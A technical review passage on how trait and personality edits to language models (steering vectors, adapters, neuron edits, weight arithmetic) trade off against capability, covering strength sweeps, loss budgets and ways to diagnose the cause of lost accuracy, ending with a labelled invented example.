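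SteerScope also measures the losses in languages the developer didn't train on. When Yang and colleagues gave instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the 9B adapter's relevance loss rose from 0.19 to 0.51. A-PSR's rose only from 0.20 to 0.27, and the model-written prompt's from 0.04 to 0.08. The mean-difference vector's loss was 0.67. All four methods expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, so a test of expression alone would have missed the differences in relevance.

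### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned weights

A developer can also treat a weight edit like a steering vector, by computing a direction in the space of weights and adding a multiple of it. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on dialogues for the high and low end of each Big Five trait, 10,000 dialogues at a time. Subtracting the original weights $\theta_0$ from the fine-tuned weights $\theta_p$ gives a *personality vector*, which they then add to the model at any chosen strength:

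$$\phi_p = \theta_p - \theta_0, \qquad \theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,\phi_p$$

As with a LoRA adapter's scale, $\alpha = 1$ gives the edit as trained.

The vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes that have nothing to do with the trait. If the dialogues are short and informal, the model learns to be brief and informal as well. Contrastive weight arithmetic removes some of this by subtracting two opposite fine-tunes:

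$$\theta_{\text{high}} - \theta_{\text{low}} = \phi_{\text{high}} - \phi_{\text{low}}$$

Subtracting one fine-tune from the other cancels the original weights and any change the two fine-tunes share, just as CAA's subtraction cancels the shared question. If $\phi_{\text{high}} = d + t$ and $\phi_{\text{low}} = d - t$, where $d$ is the shared change and $t$ is the trait-specific change, the difference is $2t$. Real fine-tunes won't be exact opposites, but shared changes do occur, since the neutral adapter in *Persona Cartography* altered behaviour without a target trait. If much of the capability loss comes from $d$, the contrastive version should lose less capability at the same level of trait expression.

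Sun and colleagues compute their own vectors by subtracting the original weights, so the vectors keep the shared part. Their results are still encouraging for weight edits. With strengths up to 2, agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, while NPTI, the neuron edit of Deng and colleagues, covered only 3.0 to 4.2. When Sun and colleagues added a vector for a single trait, scores on AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model to rate replies to everyday instructions, stayed stable over the whole range. When they added vectors for all five traits at once, AlpacaEval scores fell once the strengths summed to more than 2, so they kept each strength at 0.4 or below.

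AlpacaEval is a weak test of reasoning because its judge rates the reply as a whole and most everyday instructions don't depend on a chain of exact steps. Its results are therefore weak evidence that weight arithmetic allows a wider range of expression without harming reasoning, which would be a strong argument for the method. Zheng and colleagues found NPTI's largest losses on GSM8K. The comparison between NPTI and personality vectors covers only trait scores, so it doesn't show which would solve more arithmetic problems at the same level of agreeableness.

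## How the loss grows with edit strength

Once a developer has built an edit, strength is the easiest setting to change. Most of the experiments so far tested a single strength, so they don't show whether a slightly weaker edit would have avoided most of the loss. A few researchers have varied the strength and tracked both the behaviour and the capability loss.

### Comparing strengths across layers and models

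The same multiplier can be a weak edit in one model and a strong one in another. For example, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which tests persona vectors against sycophancy, uses multipliers of up to 5,000 for a Gemma model but only up to 500 for a Qwen model, whose activations are smaller at the chosen layer.

Raj's relative strength corrects for this:

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,m}{r}$$

Here $m$ is the length of the steering vector and $r$ is the average length of the residual stream vector at that layer when the model runs without steering.

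Suppose a steering vector has length 5 and the multiplier is 3, so the added vector has length 15. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports residual stream lengths of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24 in a model with two billion parameters. The same edit has a relative strength of 15/75 = 0.20 at layer 22 and 15/188 = 0.08 at layer 24. Reaching 0.20 at layer 24 would require a multiplier of about 7.5.

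Raj's $r$ is an average over tokens, so the edit is larger relative to the stream vector for tokens whose stream vector is unusually short. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* avoids this by scaling the added vector to the length of each token's stream vector. Some methods have no equivalent of $\eta$, because they rotate the activation or blend it with a second one instead of adding a vector.

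Edits with the same $\eta$ can cause different amounts of damage. *Look Before You Steer* found that coefficients in a range that worked at layer 22 made the text incoherent at layer 24. The paper's explanation is that the push from a given coefficient scales with the norm of the residual stream, which made it about 2.5 times as large at layer 24. But a push that scales this way has the same $\eta$ at both layers, so the damage must depend on something else, such as how close the edit is to the output.

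The strengths of neuron edits are even harder to compare. In NPTI, $\gamma$ multiplies a neuron's 95th-percentile activation, while in DPN-LE it multiplies the mean difference in activation between high-trait and low-trait texts. The settings of 1.4 and 0.8 in the earlier comparison are therefore in different units. An adapter's scale also has no absolute meaning, since a scale of 1 is the strength the adapter had when training stopped.

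### A simple model of weak edits

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that trait expression rises in proportion to strength, and that the capability loss is the sum of a linear and a quadratic term:

$$T(\alpha) = c\,\alpha, \qquad L(\alpha) = a\,\alpha + b\,\alpha^2$$

If $a$ is close to zero, doubling the strength of a weak edit doubles its effect on the trait but quadruples the loss.

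If $a$ isn't zero, the linear term dominates when the edit is weak enough, and its sign depends on the direction of the edit. Editing in one direction then lowers the score even at low strength, while editing in the other raises it slightly until the quadratic term becomes larger. For example, Yu and colleagues steered models along moral values. At a relative strength of 0.4, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 0.7 points on MMLU when they raised a value and 2.9 when they lowered it. If the quadratic model above were exact, the quadratic term would be the average of the two losses, 1.8 points, and the linear term would add 1.1 points to the loss when lowering a value and subtract 1.1 when raising it. At half the strength, the model would lose 1.0 point when a value was lowered and gain 0.1 when it was raised. With 2,000 questions, however, the difference between the two directions could be partly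 noise.

There are theoretical reasons to expect a small linear term in some cases. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied a simplified model that predicts its training text perfectly. For each possible next token $z$, let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of the token in texts that show the target concept, minus the average in texts that don't. Steering multiplies the token's probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a given context, the average loss in predicting the next token then rises by

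$$\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\alpha M}\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[M] \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(M)\,\alpha^2$$

where the averages are over the unsteered model's predictions. The linear parts cancel because those predictions already match the text, so a small change in any direction can only make them worse.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then steered eleven real models, with between nine million and eight billion parameters, towards concepts such as joy and optimism, and measured how well they predicted a million tokens of web text. In every model, the loss was lowest near zero steering strength and rose in both directions. They conclude that steering always harms performance, which is too strong for trait edits. A model that has become more joyful should predict ordinary web text less well because it now assigns higher probability to different words, so part of the increase in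 loss comes from the intended change in manner.

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar curve for question answering. The derivation assumes that steering adds random noise to the scores of answers unrelated to the target behaviour. The noise raises a wrong answer's score about as often as it lowers it. But probabilities depend on scores exponentially, so the rises outweigh the falls, and on average the correct answer loses probability in proportion to $\alpha^2$. When Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B and its chat version, the probability of the correct answer on three MMLU subjects roughly followed this curve. The target behaviour changed steadily at first and then levelled off.

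The noise assumption is doubtful for personality. An edit towards extraversion may make every reply longer and chattier, which would shift scores on a test with a word limit in a consistent direction, so the linear term could be large. Neither argument applies directly to benchmark accuracy, because accuracy changes only when a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.

### DPN-LE's strength sweep

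Zheng and colleagues ran DPN-LE on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at five strengths and had a judge score trait expression and fluency, each out of 10. The table shows averages over the five traits. The last column shows the loss expected at the other strengths if the curve were purely quadratic, based on the loss at strength 0.8.

| Strength | Trait score | Fluency | Fluency loss from 10 | Quadratic prediction |
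|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.32 | 9.98 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 8.59 | 9.33 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 | 8.85 | 8.17 | 1.83 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 8.49 | 5.42 | 4.58 | 0.53 |

Trait expression increases nearly in proportion to edit strength up to 1.0, as the simple model predicts. An unedited model would score about 6, so the gain is 1.3 at strength 0.5 and 2.6 at strength 1.0.

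The fluency loss grows faster than a quadratic would predict. It increases about 4.5-fold between strengths 0.8 and 1.0, compared with 1.6-fold for a quadratic, and 6.8-fold between 1.0 and 1.5, compared with 2.25-fold. Over the whole range, it grows roughly with the fifth power of strength. These figures assume a baseline of 10 because Zheng and colleagues don't report the unedited model's fluency, but the score of 9.98 at strength 0.5 suggests that the assumption is close.

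The averages also combine traits that break down at different strengths:

| Trait | Trait score at 1.0 | At 1.2 | At 1.5 | Fluency at 1.0 | At 1.2 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 8.28 | 8.77 | 9.51 | 9.76 | 9.56 | 8.74 |
| Conscientiousness | 8.15 | 8.61 | 9.19 | 9.73 | 9.00 | 6.84 |
| Extraversion | 8.39 | 8.07 | 6.20 | 9.20 | 7.61 | 2.67 |
| Neuroticism | 9.62 | 9.85 | 9.71 | 9.75 | 9.10 | 5.35 |
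| Openness | 8.49 | 8.97 | 7.82 | 8.22 | 5.56 | 3.52 |

At strength 1.5, the agreeableness edits still produce fairly fluent text, while the extraversion edits produce almost none. Raising the extraversion edits from 1.0 to 1.5 makes the text less fluent and also makes it express the trait much less. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), which steers the Big Five through sparse-autoencoder features, also finds a different best strength for each trait. A strength that is safe for agreeableness may therefore not be safe for openness.

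The sweep is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. In the sweep, openness reaches 8.97 at strength 1.2, but Zheng and colleagues list its best score as 8.58, with strengths of 0.8 for the high edit and 1.0 for the low one. They may have taken fluency into account when choosing those strengths.

In the same sweep, the weighted version of DPN-LE seems to do little that the plain version wouldn't do at a lower strength. The weights only shrink the edit, by up to a quarter. At strength 1.2, the weighted version has a trait score of 8.68 and a fluency of 8.84. Interpolating between the plain version's results at strengths 1.0 and 1.2 gives a fluency of about 8.9 at the same trait score. Zheng and colleagues call the weighted version more robust because its fluency at strength 1.5 is 6.58, compared with 5.42 for the plain version, but this compares the two versions at the same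 strength rather than the same trait score.

Editing more neurons also strengthens an edit. With the multiplier fixed at 1.0, Zheng and colleagues raised the share of edited neurons from 0.5% to 3%. The trait score rose only from 8.59 to 8.68, while fluency fell from 9.33 to 7.78. Most of the useful effect evidently came from the first 0.5% of neurons.

Arithmetic declines at lower edit strengths than fluency does. At strength 0.8, GSM8K accuracy had fallen by 7.7 points on average, while fluency had barely fallen. Zheng and colleagues tested GSM8K only at this strength, so how the arithmetic loss grows with strength is unknown.

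### Why the loss speeds up and then levels off

The accumulation of errors over a long reply can't alone explain why the loss speeds up. Suppose the chance of a ruinous error at each token is $k\alpha^2$. The share of $n$-token replies that contain such an error is then about $1 - e^{-nk\alpha^2}$, which never grows faster than $\alpha^2$, however long the replies are.

A threshold is a more likely cause. When one token is much more probable than the others, a weak edit rarely changes what the model writes, but a stronger edit can change many of these choices at once. The judge may also make the growth look steeper than it is, because it can give slightly awkward text full marks for fluency and so understate the loss at low strength.

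Xu and colleagues propose that the damage depends on how far an edit pushes activations outside the region they occupied in training, where later layers can process them reliably. To test this, they gave a model a question with two prewritten answers, one that fits the target concept and one that opposes it. Both are sensible replies, so they used their combined probability to measure general ability. That probability stayed near its peak for weak edits, fell as the edits became stronger, then levelled off. Steering vectors, LoRA adapters and edits to a single weight matrix all produced this pattern.

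This explanation is plausible, but the good fit is weak evidence for it because Xu and colleagues chose a formula with the right general shape. Their measure also penalises any change of wording, since a model that gives more probability to a third good answer gives less to the two prewritten ones.

The levelling off at very high strength has a firmer explanation. Each part of a layer rescales its input to a standard size. If the added vector is far longer than everything else in the residual stream, the rescaled input depends only on that vector's direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the model's predictions then depend on the steering vector alone and no longer on the prompt. When they steered towards joy at a multiplier of 200, the most probable next words included "happiness" and "laughter" whatever the prompt. The loss then stops growing because multiple-choice accuracy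 would already be near chance and accuracy on written problems near zero.

Whether trait expression also appears to fall depends partly on the judge. Zheng and colleagues' judge looked for a personality, which is hard to recognise in broken text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instructed their judge to accept any related word, even in a nonsensical sentence, and their scores mostly kept rising with strength. A developer using such a judge could mistake a collapsed model for a successfully edited one.

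### Steering within a loss budget

The sweeps above vary edit strength, but a developer usually starts with a limit on acceptable capability loss. Raj set limits of 1, 3 and 5 points and looked for the strongest behavioural effect within each. The study covers four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards. None of the behaviours is a Big Five trait or a Schwartz value.

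For each model and behaviour, Raj chose the layer where CAA had the largest effect, without looking at capability, then tested multipliers from −2 to 2 at that layer. A multiplier was acceptable if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in score stayed within the budget for capability loss on all three protected tests (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag). Raj took the acceptable multiplier with the largest effect in each direction, or zero if none was both acceptable and useful. This gave 56 choices for each budget, which Raj then tested on new questions. An edit passed if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the budget.

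| Loss budget | Choices above zero strength | Survived on new questions | Survivors as a share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) | 77% |

The edits changed behaviour almost as much on the new questions as on the selection questions, raising the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 and 0.125 respectively. Most failures under the 1-point budget were due to capability loss.

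Some of those edits may have done no harm. MMLU and HellaSwag had 1,500 questions each. If an edit changes only 4% of the answers on a test that size, and each change is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the 95% margin of error is about 1 point. The edit can therefore fail by chance even if it causes no loss on average.

The test that most tightly limited edit strength also varied by model. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other three, so a developer who limited only the loss on MMLU might have allowed edits that were too strong.

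### Losses outside the protected tests

Raj evaluated the edits chosen under the 3-point budget on two tests that had not been used to choose them. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, so the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token fell by about 6%. As with web text, some of the perplexity increase could be a harmless change in style.

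The arithmetic result is less certain than its size suggests. Each model was tested on only 64 problems per edit, and for 42 of the 56 edits the confidence interval for the change included zero. Raj also compared all 14 edits of a model with the same 64 baseline answers, so a baseline score that was high by chance would exaggerate all 14 losses. Still, an average loss more than three times the budget is a good reason to include written problems when choosing an edit strength.

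Stronger edits tended to do more damage on both tests. The rank correlation between edit strength $\eta$ and the increase in language-modelling loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 0.82. For the loss of arithmetic accuracy it was 0.57, perhaps lower because a 64-question test is noisy. Both correlations are across different edits, so they don't show how the loss grows as a single edit gets stronger.

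$\eta$ does not make edit strengths comparable across models. The linear correlation between $\eta$ and language-modelling loss was between 0.71 and 0.94 within each model, but only 0.63 when Raj pooled all four. The pooled correlation would be higher if every model followed the same line, so the same relative strength probably increases the loss more in some models than in others.

The 3-point limit also didn't prevent some replies from running on. Twelve replies, all from Llama 3.1, were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. Seven were among the 24 replies produced with steering away from refusal, and five were among the 24 produced with steering towards hallucination. Both edits had met the limit on the selection questions, but those questions never required the model to end a reply, so they couldn't have revealed the problem.

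### Scaling and combining adapters

The best evidence on weight edits comes from *Persona Cartography*, whose Big Five adapters developers can scale like steering vectors. Trait expression mostly rose steadily with scale. To measure the capability loss, Baines and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B five adapters at once, one for each trait, with random scales, and plotted its MMLU score against the sum of the scales. Up to a sum of about 2, the loss was probably small. Beyond that, a loss became much more likely, but its size was hard to predict and depended on which adapters were combined. Larger models lost much less.

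Sun and colleagues also found a limit of about 2 when they added fine-tuned personality vectors for all five traits, although they used a different test. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the strength of an edit at a scale of 1 depends on how each group trained it.

A limit of 2 on the sum of the scales doesn't mean that one adapter is safe at a scale of 2. The adapters are all about the same size, so if they point in unrelated directions, five adapters at a scale of 0.4 change the weights only about 0.9 times as much as one adapter at a scale of 1, because $\sqrt{5 \times 0.4^2} \approx 0.9$. One adapter at a scale of 2 changes the weights more than twice as much as those five combined, and under a quadratic model the capability loss would be five times as large. Some of the adapters are similar, so the real difference is probably smaller, but a developer should test a single adapter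 before doubling its scale.

As with Raj's protected tests, a stable MMLU score here doesn't rule out damage to written solutions.

### A procedure for choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the edit strength at which the model clearly breaks down, then searching lower strengths for the largest effect within a quality limit. The procedure below also separates selection from final testing, following Raj.

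1. **Set the targets first.** Decide how much trait expression the application needs and how many points it can afford to lose on each test. Include at least one test with long written solutions, and count replies that don't end as failures.
2. **Choose a range of strengths.** For a steering vector, convert the multipliers to $\eta$ and include zero. For an adapter, start well below a scale of 1. Use small steps, since DPN-LE's fluency loss more than quadrupled when the strength rose by a quarter.
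3. **Find the upper limit.** Generate a few dozen replies at each strength and read them. Discard every strength at which the text breaks down or ignores the prompt. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) uses a simple rule of this kind and discards a setting if the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. That is lenient for a product, because it accepts a model that fails one task in five.
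4. **Measure the trait and the losses below that limit.** Use a set of selection questions and compare each strength with the unedited model on the same questions. Keep only the strengths for which the lower end of the interval for the change in score is within the budget.
5. **Take the weakest strength that expresses the trait enough.** Raj takes the one with the largest effect within the budget, which suits a study of how far steering can go. A developer usually has no use for the extra effect. Raising DPN-LE's strength from 1.0 to 1.2 added 0.26 to the trait score and took 1.16 off fluency.
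6. **Fix the strength and test it on new questions.** Add at least one ability that played no part in the selection. If the edit fails, choose a weaker strength and test it on another new set, because repeated attempts on the same questions will eventually produce a lucky pass.
7. **Repeat the procedure for every trait, direction and model.** Extraversion and agreeableness broke down at very different strengths in the same model, and the high and low edits of a trait can differ as well.

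If no strength meets both targets, the developer needs a different edit. A prompt is the easiest alternative to try, followed by a trained vector or an adapter.

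## Finding the cause of a measured loss

The remedy for a lower test score depends on how the edit caused it, which the score alone doesn't show. If the edited model has only stopped writing its answers in the expected format, a clearer prompt may be enough. If the edit disturbs neurons that the model needs for arithmetic, the developer has to weaken the edit or build a different one. The table lists four possible causes, starting with the easiest to test. A single edit can have several of them.

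| Cause | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| *Changed form*: replies are shorter or in an unexpected format, but the ability remains | The loss shrinks once the scoring ignores format and both models write full working | Score flexibly, then ask both models for every step |
| *Acting in character*: the model does badly because the character would | A prompt for the same character lowers the unedited model's score too | Use a persona prompt at matched trait expression |
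| *Out-of-range activations*: any equally disruptive push would confuse later layers | Random vectors do as much damage | Steer with random vectors |
| *Shared parts*: neurons or directions that carry the trait also serve reasoning | The trait edit does more damage than random ones, mostly through the parts that reasoning uses | Split the edit and apply each part separately |

### Changed form

Ong and colleagues have the broadest evidence on how steering changes the form of replies. They built mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours, such as empathy and taking the initiative, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The team applied these vectors at five strengths to up to 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours. They measured the side effect of steering one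 behaviour on another as the slope of the second behaviour's score against steering strength.

In each model, a single axis explains about 64% of the variance in these side effects. The axis runs from terse replies to elaborate ones with examples and step-by-step guidance. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 on a scale from 1 to 4. In unsteered replies, the strongest axis explains only about 10% of the variance, so the pattern comes from steering rather than from overlap between the judge's questions.

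The axis reflects more than reply length, since it remained dominant after Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that length could predict. But a change in length is a good warning sign that an edit has moved replies along the axis, because the change in length and the distance moved correlated at about 0.93.

Ong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so the link to arithmetic is an inference. Small models need written steps to solve GSM8K problems, and an edit that makes them terse may remove some of those steps. To test this, a developer can ask both models to write out every step and see whether the accuracy gap closes. The developer can also ask the unedited model to be as brief as the edited one. If its accuracy falls by the same amount, brevity alone could explain the loss.

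Multiple-choice tests have a different problem with form, because steering can favour an answer's letter over its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from questions about social norms, where A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then gave the letters new meanings and used the same vectors. Averaged over four models, the vectors favoured the old letters more than the intended meanings under all five new assignments. On a different set of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meanings instead.

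A vector that makes the model favour one answer letter could lower its MMLU accuracy on questions where another letter is correct. Rotating the options so that each correct answer appears once under every letter would reveal this. If the loss depends heavily on which letter is correct, the score probably understates how much knowledge the model has kept.

### Acting in character

Careless people make more arithmetic mistakes than careful people, and a model that imitates a careless person may too. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) tested conscientiousness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its method, PAS, trains a linear probe on each attention head, using "yes" and "no" answers to statements from a personality questionnaire. PAS then shifts the output of the heads with the most accurate probes, choosing the strength that best reproduces a given person's answers.

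One study steered a language model to imitate two fictional people, one extremely conscientious and one the opposite, and gave it eight reasoning tests. Four of the tests, including GSM8K, were arithmetic word problems. The others covered common sense, multi-step factual questions, dates and keeping track of coin flips. Raising conscientiousness improved the results on all eight tests. The GSM8K score was 73.47% without steering, 74.15% with conscientiousness raised and 72.75% with it lowered.

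Zhu and colleagues conclude that raising conscientiousness significantly improves reasoning. The GSM8K result alone can't support this. If they used the full test set, each difference is only nine or ten problems, and the unpaired margin of error is about 3.4 points. Better evidence is that all eight scores rose, which would happen by chance only once in 256 tries if the edit had no effect. The effect may be small because the edit was weak. In a comparison that Zheng and colleagues reproduce, PAS scored 6.69 out of 10 for conscientiousness, and a model with no edit would score about 6.

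Other edits give mixed results. NPTI reduces arithmetic accuracy less when raising conscientiousness than when lowering it, as expected if the model is acting in character, but DPN-LE reduces it more when raising conscientiousness. A conscientious model may also write out more steps, so a developer should first check whether the form of the answers has changed.

*Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) found a clearer link between character and performance in steered models used as graders. Wu and Henriksson steered Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b towards and away from seven traits, including evil, optimism and humour. Each version graded 4,500 simulated student answers to school questions in science and English. Models steered towards evil or impoliteness graded more harshly, and those steered towards goodness or optimism graded more leniently. Random damage would be unlikely to shift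 grades in directions that fit the traits. The average grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by at most 0.03 in the Qwen models but rose by 0.233 in gpt-oss-20b when it was steered away from evil.

It is less clear that the steered models became worse at grading, because Wu and Henriksson compared them with the unsteered models, not with human graders. Without steering, gpt-oss-20b gave the answers an average score of 0.525, while the two Qwen models averaged 0.760 and 0.709 on the same answers. The most lenient steered version of gpt-oss-20b had an average closer to the Qwen averages than the original did.

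A large fall in score doesn't require internal damage, since persona prompts can also cause one without editing the model's internals. This suggests that acting in character can itself lower scores. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* reports that persona prompts lowered strict instruction-following accuracy by 17 to 30 points in all eight models tested, although the replies had more expert depth. Handa and colleagues' prompts lowered Gemma-2-2B's MMLU score by about 7 points.

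A persona prompt can lower scores for reasons unrelated to the character it describes. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested prompts that describe the model as an expert. Even the most minimal prompt lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, although a model acting like an expert should have done better. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that irrelevant details, such as names or colours, often lowered performance, even in the largest models.

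The right comparison is therefore between the trait prompt and an irrelevant persona prompt of similar length. The difference may be small. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), a negatively described student persona lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.0027 on average. But the experiment measured only a single answer token, so the model had no chance to make careless mistakes in its working.

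### Activations outside their normal range

Xu and colleagues attribute capability loss to activations that leave the region later layers can process reliably. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding either a random vector or a mean-difference vector almost surely produces activations that no ordinary prompt could. This result can't explain a loss by itself, because it should apply to harmless edits as well as harmful ones. The damage must also depend on how far the edit pushes the activations and in which direction.

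Random-vector controls can help show whether a loss comes from how far an edit moves the model or from the direction of the edit, but most published ones measure behaviour, not ability. Raj ran such controls on 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength, comparing each real vector with 20 random vectors of the same length and 20 more scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors raised the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while the random ones had almost no effect. The real vectors also lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 10 points, but Raj did not test the random vectors on GSM8K. That test would have shown how much of the loss was related to the target behaviours.

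*Cross-Family Universality* found that strong random vectors disrupted arithmetic, so generic damage does occur at high strength. It is unclear whether most trait edits are strong enough for this to matter.

Another easy test is to reverse the vector. In a second experiment, Wu and Henriksson had the steered models write short answers to ten school questions, ten times each, and GPT-5.2 graded them from 0 to 1. Steering Qwen3-4B towards humour lowered the average grade by 0.42. Steering it away from any of the seven traits also lowered the grade, and the "serious" and "factual" directions were among the most harmful. A factual character should be good at science questions, so acting in character can't explain this result. The failures included invented evidence, contradictions and leaked planning text.

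Wu and Henriksson conclude that persona vectors often disturb the model instead of controlling its style. The Qwen3-4B results fit that conclusion, but the two did not test random vectors for comparison, so the loss could also arise because the trait and reasoning share parts of the model. If reasoning depends on the same direction as the trait, steering strongly toward or away from the trait could harm reasoning.

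The results for the other models are harder to interpret. None of the 14 edits to Qwen3-32B had a significant effect, but all three models received the same multiplier, with no adjustment for the length of their residual-stream vectors. The edits may therefore have been relatively weaker in the larger Qwen model.

Wu and Henriksson also found that performance degraded more on English questions than on science questions, by a factor of 3.7 in Qwen3-4B and 11 in Qwen3-32B. The second figure is unreliable because it compares averages of absolute changes. Noise alone makes such averages positive, and it inflates them more for questions with more variable grades.

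### Parts shared by the trait and reasoning

Zheng and colleagues conclude from their tests of NPTI that many neurons are involved in both personality and general knowledge. This is plausible, but they never measured the overlap. Their evidence is the loss of accuracy and plots made with principal component analysis, which reduces thousands of activations to the two dimensions along which they vary most. The plots show separate clusters for prompts with high-trait and low-trait descriptions, and this separation guided DPN-LE's choice of layers.

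Zheng and colleagues say that neurons in the area where the clusters meet are multifunctional. But each point in the plots represents a prompt, so a point between the clusters doesn't identify a neuron with two functions. The plots also include no activations from arithmetic or quiz questions. Later in the paper, they describe the overlap with reasoning as a hypothesis and suggest that future methods could exclude neurons that are active in reasoning.

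The clusters show that the model's activations contain information about which kind of description is in the prompt. Some of that information may concern the wording, since the two groups of prompts contain different descriptions. The clusters don't show that the model uses this information to produce a personality, or that the neurons involved have no other function. The near-zero correlation across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours suggests that the clusters also don't predict how well an edit will work.

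Zheng and colleagues' neuron counts show that traits share neurons. In layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, between 21% and 41% of neurons respond very differently to high and low descriptions of any one trait. The shares for the five traits add up to 144%, so at least 11% of the neurons must respond to more than one trait. With groups this large, some of these neurons probably also matter for reasoning just by chance. If 29% of neurons respond to a trait and an unrelated 29% matter for arithmetic, about 8% will do both.

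DPN-LE changes far fewer neurons than NPTI and loses less arithmetic accuracy on average. Shared parts would predict this, but so would out-of-range activations, because DPN-LE also disturbs the model less. A proper test needs activations from the reasoning task itself:

1. Run the unedited model on arithmetic problems with known solutions. Replace one neuron's activation at a time with its average and record how much the probability of the correct solution falls.
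2. Divide the neurons in the trait edit into those that matter for arithmetic and those that don't.
3. Edit each group separately, adjusting the strengths until trait expression is equal.
4. Compare accuracy on new problems. As a control, make equally large changes to random neurons.

If shared neurons cause the loss, editing the arithmetic group should cost much more accuracy than editing the other group.

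A steering vector $v$ can be split in a similar way. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 in the residual stream, chosen because small changes along them have the largest effect on the probability of correct solutions. Then

$$v_{\parallel} = UU^\top v, \qquad v_{\perp} = v - v_{\parallel}$$

Here $v_{\parallel}$ is the part of the vector that arithmetic is sensitive to, and $v_{\perp}$ is the rest. If $v_{\perp}$ still produces the trait with a smaller loss of accuracy, the developer has found a cause of the loss and a better edit. If removing $v_{\parallel}$ also removes the trait, the trait and arithmetic probably depend on the same directions, and no fixed vector at that layer is likely to produce the trait without affecting arithmetic.

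Two experiments suggest that such a split can work. Gao and colleagues used the same formula to isolate the part of a vector that affects answer letters. That part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect on the letters. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removes a small component from steering vectors. This barely changes their direction and length, but it makes their curvature, a measure of how sharply the model's behaviour reacts to changes in the vector, 1.7 to 12 times smaller. Neither experiment tested reasoning, but both show that a small part of a vector can produce a large share of its effect.

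### An invented case, from start to finish

Suppose a developer steers an eight-billion-parameter model to be spontaneous and casual for a game character, and the model's score on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems falls from 76% to 61%. The table shows how the loss changes during the diagnosis. This case and all its numbers are invented.

| Test condition | Unedited | Steered | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|
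| Strict scoring | 76% | 61% | 15 |
| Flexible scoring | 76% | 65% | 11 |
| Flexible scoring, with a request for every step | 76% | 69% | 7 |
| The same, at half the edit strength | 76% | 74% | 2 |

The developer first checks the format by reading 50 replies that the program marked wrong. Several contain the right number but end with a joke instead of the required closing line. Flexible scoring reduces the loss to 11 points, so about 4 points came from the format.

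The developer next compares the length of the models' working, which averages 90 tokens for the steered model and 150 for the original. When the developer asks both models to write out every step, the steered model's working returns to about 145 tokens and the loss falls to 7 points. A judge model rates the character as casual as before, so the request hasn't just cancelled the edit.

The developer then gives the unedited model a persona prompt, adjusting the prompt until the judge rates the model as casual as the steered one. The model scores 74% with this prompt and 75% with an irrelevant prompt of the same length, about a person who likes green. The casual character therefore seems to lower the score by about 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from noise. Acting in character is unlikely to explain most of the remaining loss, although steering might produce a more careless character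 than the prompt does.

For the fourth check, the developer makes 20 random vectors and scales each one to disrupt the model's predictions on neutral prompts as much as the trait vector does. The random vectors lower the score by 1 point on average and 3 at most, while the trait vector lowers it by 7. If the trait vector's direction didn't matter, it would cause the largest loss of the 21 vectors only about 5% of the time. Most of the remaining loss therefore seems to depend on the vector's direction, which makes shared parts the leading explanation.

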